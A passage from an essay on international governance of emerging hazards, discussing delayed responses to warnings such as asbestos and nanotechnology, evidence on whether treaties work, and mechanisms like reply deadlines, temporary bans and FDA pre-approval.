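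The low cost probably made the first treaty possible, and the trade restrictions and money for poorer countries brought in nearly everyone else. This suggests that a science body, including any technology office, should study substitutes as seriously as dangers. The Montreal Protocol has a panel of engineers and economists, many from industry, who advise governments on which uses of a chemical they can replace and when. The price of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, which probably did more to reduce resistance to climate action than any report on the damage from climate change.

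### How long warnings wait

The European Environment Agency collected the best-known cases of delay in the two volumes of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013. In one of the longest, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Ignorance cannot explain most of that delay, because Britain was already regulating asbestos dust in factories in 1931.

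France acted faster on tributyltin, a chemical used in boat paint. It restricted the chemical in 1982, after oyster farmers in Arcachon Bay lost almost all their young oysters to it in the late 1970s. The oyster farmers were an organised industry with visible losses, while asbestos workers died decades after exposure, often in different places. How quickly governments responded may have depended as much on who was harmed as on how good the evidence was.

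The 2013 volume also covers nanotechnology, whose harms were still uncertain. Hansen, Maynard and colleagues, in *Nanotechnology*, date the early warnings to Eric Drexler's 1986 book and to 1990 experiments in which very small particles of titanium dioxide and aluminium oxide inflamed rats' lungs far more than larger particles did. An American inventory of consumer products said to contain nanomaterials listed 212 in March 2006 and 1,317 five years later. Regulators still knew little about how much nanomaterial companies were making, because producers rarely published the figures. Hansen and colleagues concluded that politicians had yet to fix many weaknesses in the law and in research.

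That verdict is harsher than the history of carbon nanotubes supports. Part of the difference comes from the choice of starting date, since a historian with hindsight can nearly always find someone who was worried earlier. The first workplace limit came 15 years after the 1998 comparison with asbestos and 27 years after 1986.

The choice of cases creates a bigger problem. The 2001 volume covers hazards whose harm was already well known when they were selected, so nearly every warning in it turned out to be right, and readers cannot learn from it how often early warnings are right. To answer this objection, Steffen Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms for the second volume and concluded that only four were false, including the American alarm over swine flu in 1976. But the 88 came mainly from critics of regulation, who complain about unnecessary rules and would have had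 little reason to record warnings that governments ignored and that came to nothing.

The studies are good evidence that governments can ignore a true warning for decades, but not that they should act on every early one. A permanent science body could supply the missing figure, the share of warnings that prove justified, by publishing all its warnings and checking them years later.

### What 224 studies found about treaties

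In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest test so far of whether treaties achieve their aims. They searched for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties between three or more countries, and found 224. They converted the results to a common statistical scale so they could combine a study of child labour with one of pollution. Then they looked for features the more successful treaties shared.

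*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the results for policymakers. Asked the title question in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier answered, "Not really." Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Some treaties were associated with worse outcomes. The studies associated the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

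Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only treaty design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for a science body that would only monitor and report, though the CFC-11 case shows that monitoring can work when a treaty already has strict limits.

The review partly supports the 2020 proposal. Lopez-Claros and colleagues want binding law with penalties, which fits the finding on enforcement. But they also want nearly every country in one legislature, and treaties seemed to achieve less as more countries negotiated them. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect, unlike those from economic organisations such as the OECD. Treaties' effects also looked strongest when countries signed them, before they became law, and Poirier and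 Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may itself change how governments behave. If so, a law that a majority imposed on a reluctant state would lose some of that benefit.

Researchers disagree most openly about whether the tobacco treaty reduced smoking. Studies led by researchers at Poirier's university found no statistical evidence that it had reduced global cigarette consumption, and found that consumption had risen in low- and middle-income countries (York University, *Studies provide evidence for urgent need to tackle smoking globally*, 2019). But *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) associated the treaty with 24 million fewer young smokers over a decade.

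These findings conflict less than they seem to. The first study counted cigarettes, while the second counted people who smoked and left out China, the largest market. Countries that raised tobacco taxes sharply when they ratified the treaty saw steeper declines in smoking, so national laws may have caused much of the decline. The treaty encouraged such laws, and according to *The Legal Strength of International Health Instruments*, 80 per cent of its members passed new tobacco laws or strengthened old ones after ratifying.

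All such studies have trouble separating a treaty's effect from the reasons for joining it. One of them, *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt, 2025), found cleaner air in countries whose environmental organisations performed better. A referee who reviewed it pointed out that states choose which environmental treaties to join and set targets they can achieve. The treaty may then get credit for something its members would have done anyway.

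Other errors make treaties look less effective than they are. Isaksen (2018), a study of air pollution agreements in Europe and North America, lists spillovers and anticipation among the obstacles to measuring a treaty's effect. If a treaty encourages a cleaner technology that outsiders also adopt, members and outsiders will look alike. If members cut pollution before the treaty takes effect, a comparison of the years before and after will miss that improvement.

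Political scientists have argued for two decades about whether treaties change how governments behave. Jana von Stein proposed that the governments which accept certain rules of the International Monetary Fund are mostly those that would have complied anyway. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), that a treaty can attract willing governments and also hold them to their promises later.

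The finding on enforcement has the same weakness as the rest. Governments that expect to break a rule try not to agree to penalties for breaking it, so treaties with penalties may simply have members that are more willing to comply. The review gives strong reason to doubt that a treaty will work just because governments have signed it, but weaker reason to believe that adding penalties to it would make it succeed.

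### Four devices against delay

Governments can also change what happens when they do nothing, without creating a world legislature. A science body could learn from the track records of four mechanisms for doing this.

#### A deadline for a reply

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations. When it makes one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. The board cannot make rules, but it reports that the government, companies and others have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations.

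The exceptions show that officials can meet a deadline for replying to a recommendation without acting on it. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board began to recommend automatic systems that stop a train when the driver makes a mistake. Railways objected to the cost. Congress did not require the systems until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020, about fifty years after the Connecticut collision.

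#### A duty to explain refusal

Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee recommends a limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period. Ministers may choose a different limit, but they must publish their reasons. They accepted the recommended level for all six limits set between 2009 and 2021, even in 2011, when the cabinet was openly divided.

Keeping the promises has been harder. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting the limits did not satisfy the Act. Britain's emissions have roughly halved since 1990, but some of that fall came from replacing coal with gas before the law existed. The duty to explain is good at deterring ministers from quietly rejecting advice, because they dislike disagreeing with experts in public. But it depends on a parliament, a press and courts that will read the explanation. At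 the UN, a government would face much weaker consequences for a poor explanation, as the labour organisation has found with countries that fail to submit its conventions to their parliaments.

#### Temporary measures that lapse unless renewed

A temporary rule is easier to accept on weak evidence, because it expires even if it turns out to be a mistake. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration banned all unlisted chemical relatives of fentanyl for two years, to stop producers from evading the law by slightly altering the molecule. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. Seizures of these substances fell by about 90 per cent within two years, although China's own ban in 2019 probably helped. Deaths from ordinary fentanyl kept rising for several years, and scientists complained that the ban obstructed research on possible treatments.

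Opponents of a temporary ban only have to wait for it to expire. Congress had to renew its temporary ban on chemical relatives of fentanyl at each deadline, and the ban survived because hardly anyone wanted to be seen legalising them. A temporary ban on a profitable technology would be more likely to lapse. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a pause in commercial whaling that continues unless three-quarters of the voting members agree to change it. The commission promised to review the decision by 1990, but members have never agreed to change it. Whales have benefited, but Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

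#### Approval before release

Dahl's model for genetically modified organisms is medicines, which have the longest record of this approach. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, repeatedly sent it back for more evidence. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States, where the company had distributed samples to doctors.

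Congress changed the law in 1962 so that companies could not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration had approved it. The company has to provide the evidence, and if officials do nothing, the drug stays off the market. This is one way out of the evidence dilemma, because doing nothing is now the cautious choice.

It also keeps useful things from people who need them. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the change. Other researchers replied that many of the missing drugs would not have worked, but American patients did wait years longer than Europeans for some valuable heart medicines.

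Free riding limits how far the medicines model can extend. A country that tests medicines protects its own patients even if its neighbours test nothing, so each government has a good reason to pay for a regulator. With engineered organisms, however, every country's safety depends on the country with the weakest controls, and a government with looser rules could attract the companies that others had turned away.
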